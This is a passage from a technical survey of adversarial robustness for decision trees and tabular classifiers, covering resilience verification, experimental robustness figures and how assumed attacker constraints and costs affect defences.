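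Resilience is a stricter measure than robustness. A model is stable on an input if no allowed attack changes its class, and robust if it is also correct. It is resilient on an input x if it is robust on x and stable on every neighbour of x, where a neighbour is any record within a small distance ε of x that could have been sampled instead.

To verify resilience, they first map the regions where the model is unstable. Their example tree tests x1 ≤ 10, then x2 ≤ 5 on the left or x2 ≤ 8 on the right, and predicts +1 if the second test succeeds and −1 otherwise. The attacker can change one feature by up to 1. The analysis works in three steps:

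1. Send sets of inputs down the tree, recording for each leaf which inputs reach it unaided and which reach it only after an attack.
2. Find inputs that reach a leaf of one class unaided and a leaf of the other class after an attack. These form the unstable region. For x1 ≤ 10, it includes every input with x2 between 4 and 6.
3. Call a robust input resilient if its whole neighbourhood lies outside the unstable region.

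The input (8, 3.8) is stable, but with ε = 0.5 its neighbourhood extends to x2 = 4.3, so the model is not resilient on it.

For an ensemble, the analysis starts from the unstable regions of the individual trees. It discards any region where the ensemble's predicted class provably stays the same and splits the undecided ones into smaller pieces. It treats any region left when time runs out as unstable, so the method is sound but incomplete.

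Ordinary verifiers can prove resilience against the attacker in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, who changes one feature by up to δ, although the paper says that such verifiers cannot readily prove resilience. For each feature, the neighbours and the inputs the attacker can make from them by changing that feature fill a box that extends δ + ε on that feature and ε on the others. The model is resilient on a correctly classified input exactly when it assigns the same class throughout all these boxes, and several of the exact methods for trees can check a box. Calzavara and colleagues' new analysis has the advantage that one run covers every possible input.

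That run can take a long time. An analysis of 17 trees of depth 3 took about 16 minutes on 20 threads, and early tests suggested that data with hundreds of features, such as MNIST, would be a problem.

Robustness and resilience can differ widely. On sensor data, a single tree of depth 5 was robust on 93.3% of test records but provably resilient on only 39.9%. The verifier's approximation accounts for little of this gap, because when the team drew 100 random neighbours of each record, the tree was robust on all of them for only 40.1% of records. Ensembles did much better. An ensemble of seven ordinary trees was robust on 98.5% of records and provably resilient on 91.2%, and one of seven Treant trees scored 99.9% and 99.3%.

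Resilience assumes the worst case for each record separately, and a real test set is unlikely to contain the worst case for every record at once. When the team replaced every record in the sensor test set with a random neighbour, and repeated this 100 times, the seven ordinary trees were robust on 98.5% to 99.6% of records. The largest variation in any of these tests was about seven percentage points, on a diabetes test set of roughly 150 records. A low resilience score is therefore better evidence that many records lie close to inputs on which the tree is not robust than that the original robustness score was due to chance.

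### Constraints that are too loose or too strict

Ignoring constraints can make a model look more fragile than it is, which probably happened in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests of intrusion detectors. Treant's rules for the credit data may also exaggerate fragility, because they let the attacker change the customer's repayment history and credit limit, which a bank would normally take from its own records.

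Constraints that a real attacker can break have the opposite effect. The loan example treats the applicant's age as fixed. Kireev and colleagues price changes that require forged documents at $1,000. If the applicant can falsify a date of birth at that price, the extra income is no longer needed, and the cheapest attack costs $1,110 instead of $2,110. Several of the cost-aware spam models make a similar assumption, since their training allows no change in the expensive direction of three features. A spammer who finds cheap servers close together would face a model that was not trained against that change.

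Adding a constraint on the attacker can rule out attacks but can't make new ones possible. An attack that satisfies strict constraints still works if the real constraints are looser, but a proof of robustness that relies on strict constraints may no longer hold. This is a reason to search for attacks under strict constraints and attempt proofs under loose ones. Similarly, a model that is robust under one set of attacker costs is also robust if the real costs are higher, so the defender needs only lower bounds on them.

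But low estimates make training harder. When Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet to resist an attacker with $30 to spend on the fraud data, the model lost so much accuracy that dropping the three changeable features would have been better. They call the dependence on correct estimates the main limitation of their defences, and *Universal Robust Embeddings* leaves the effect of a wrong cost model to future work.

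A defender with an exact solver can at least find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time and solving again. In the loan example, a tenfold rise in the price of a work phone adds only $90 to the cost of the cheapest attack, while assuming the attacker can forge a date of birth lowers it by $1,000, so the lender should check dates of birth first.
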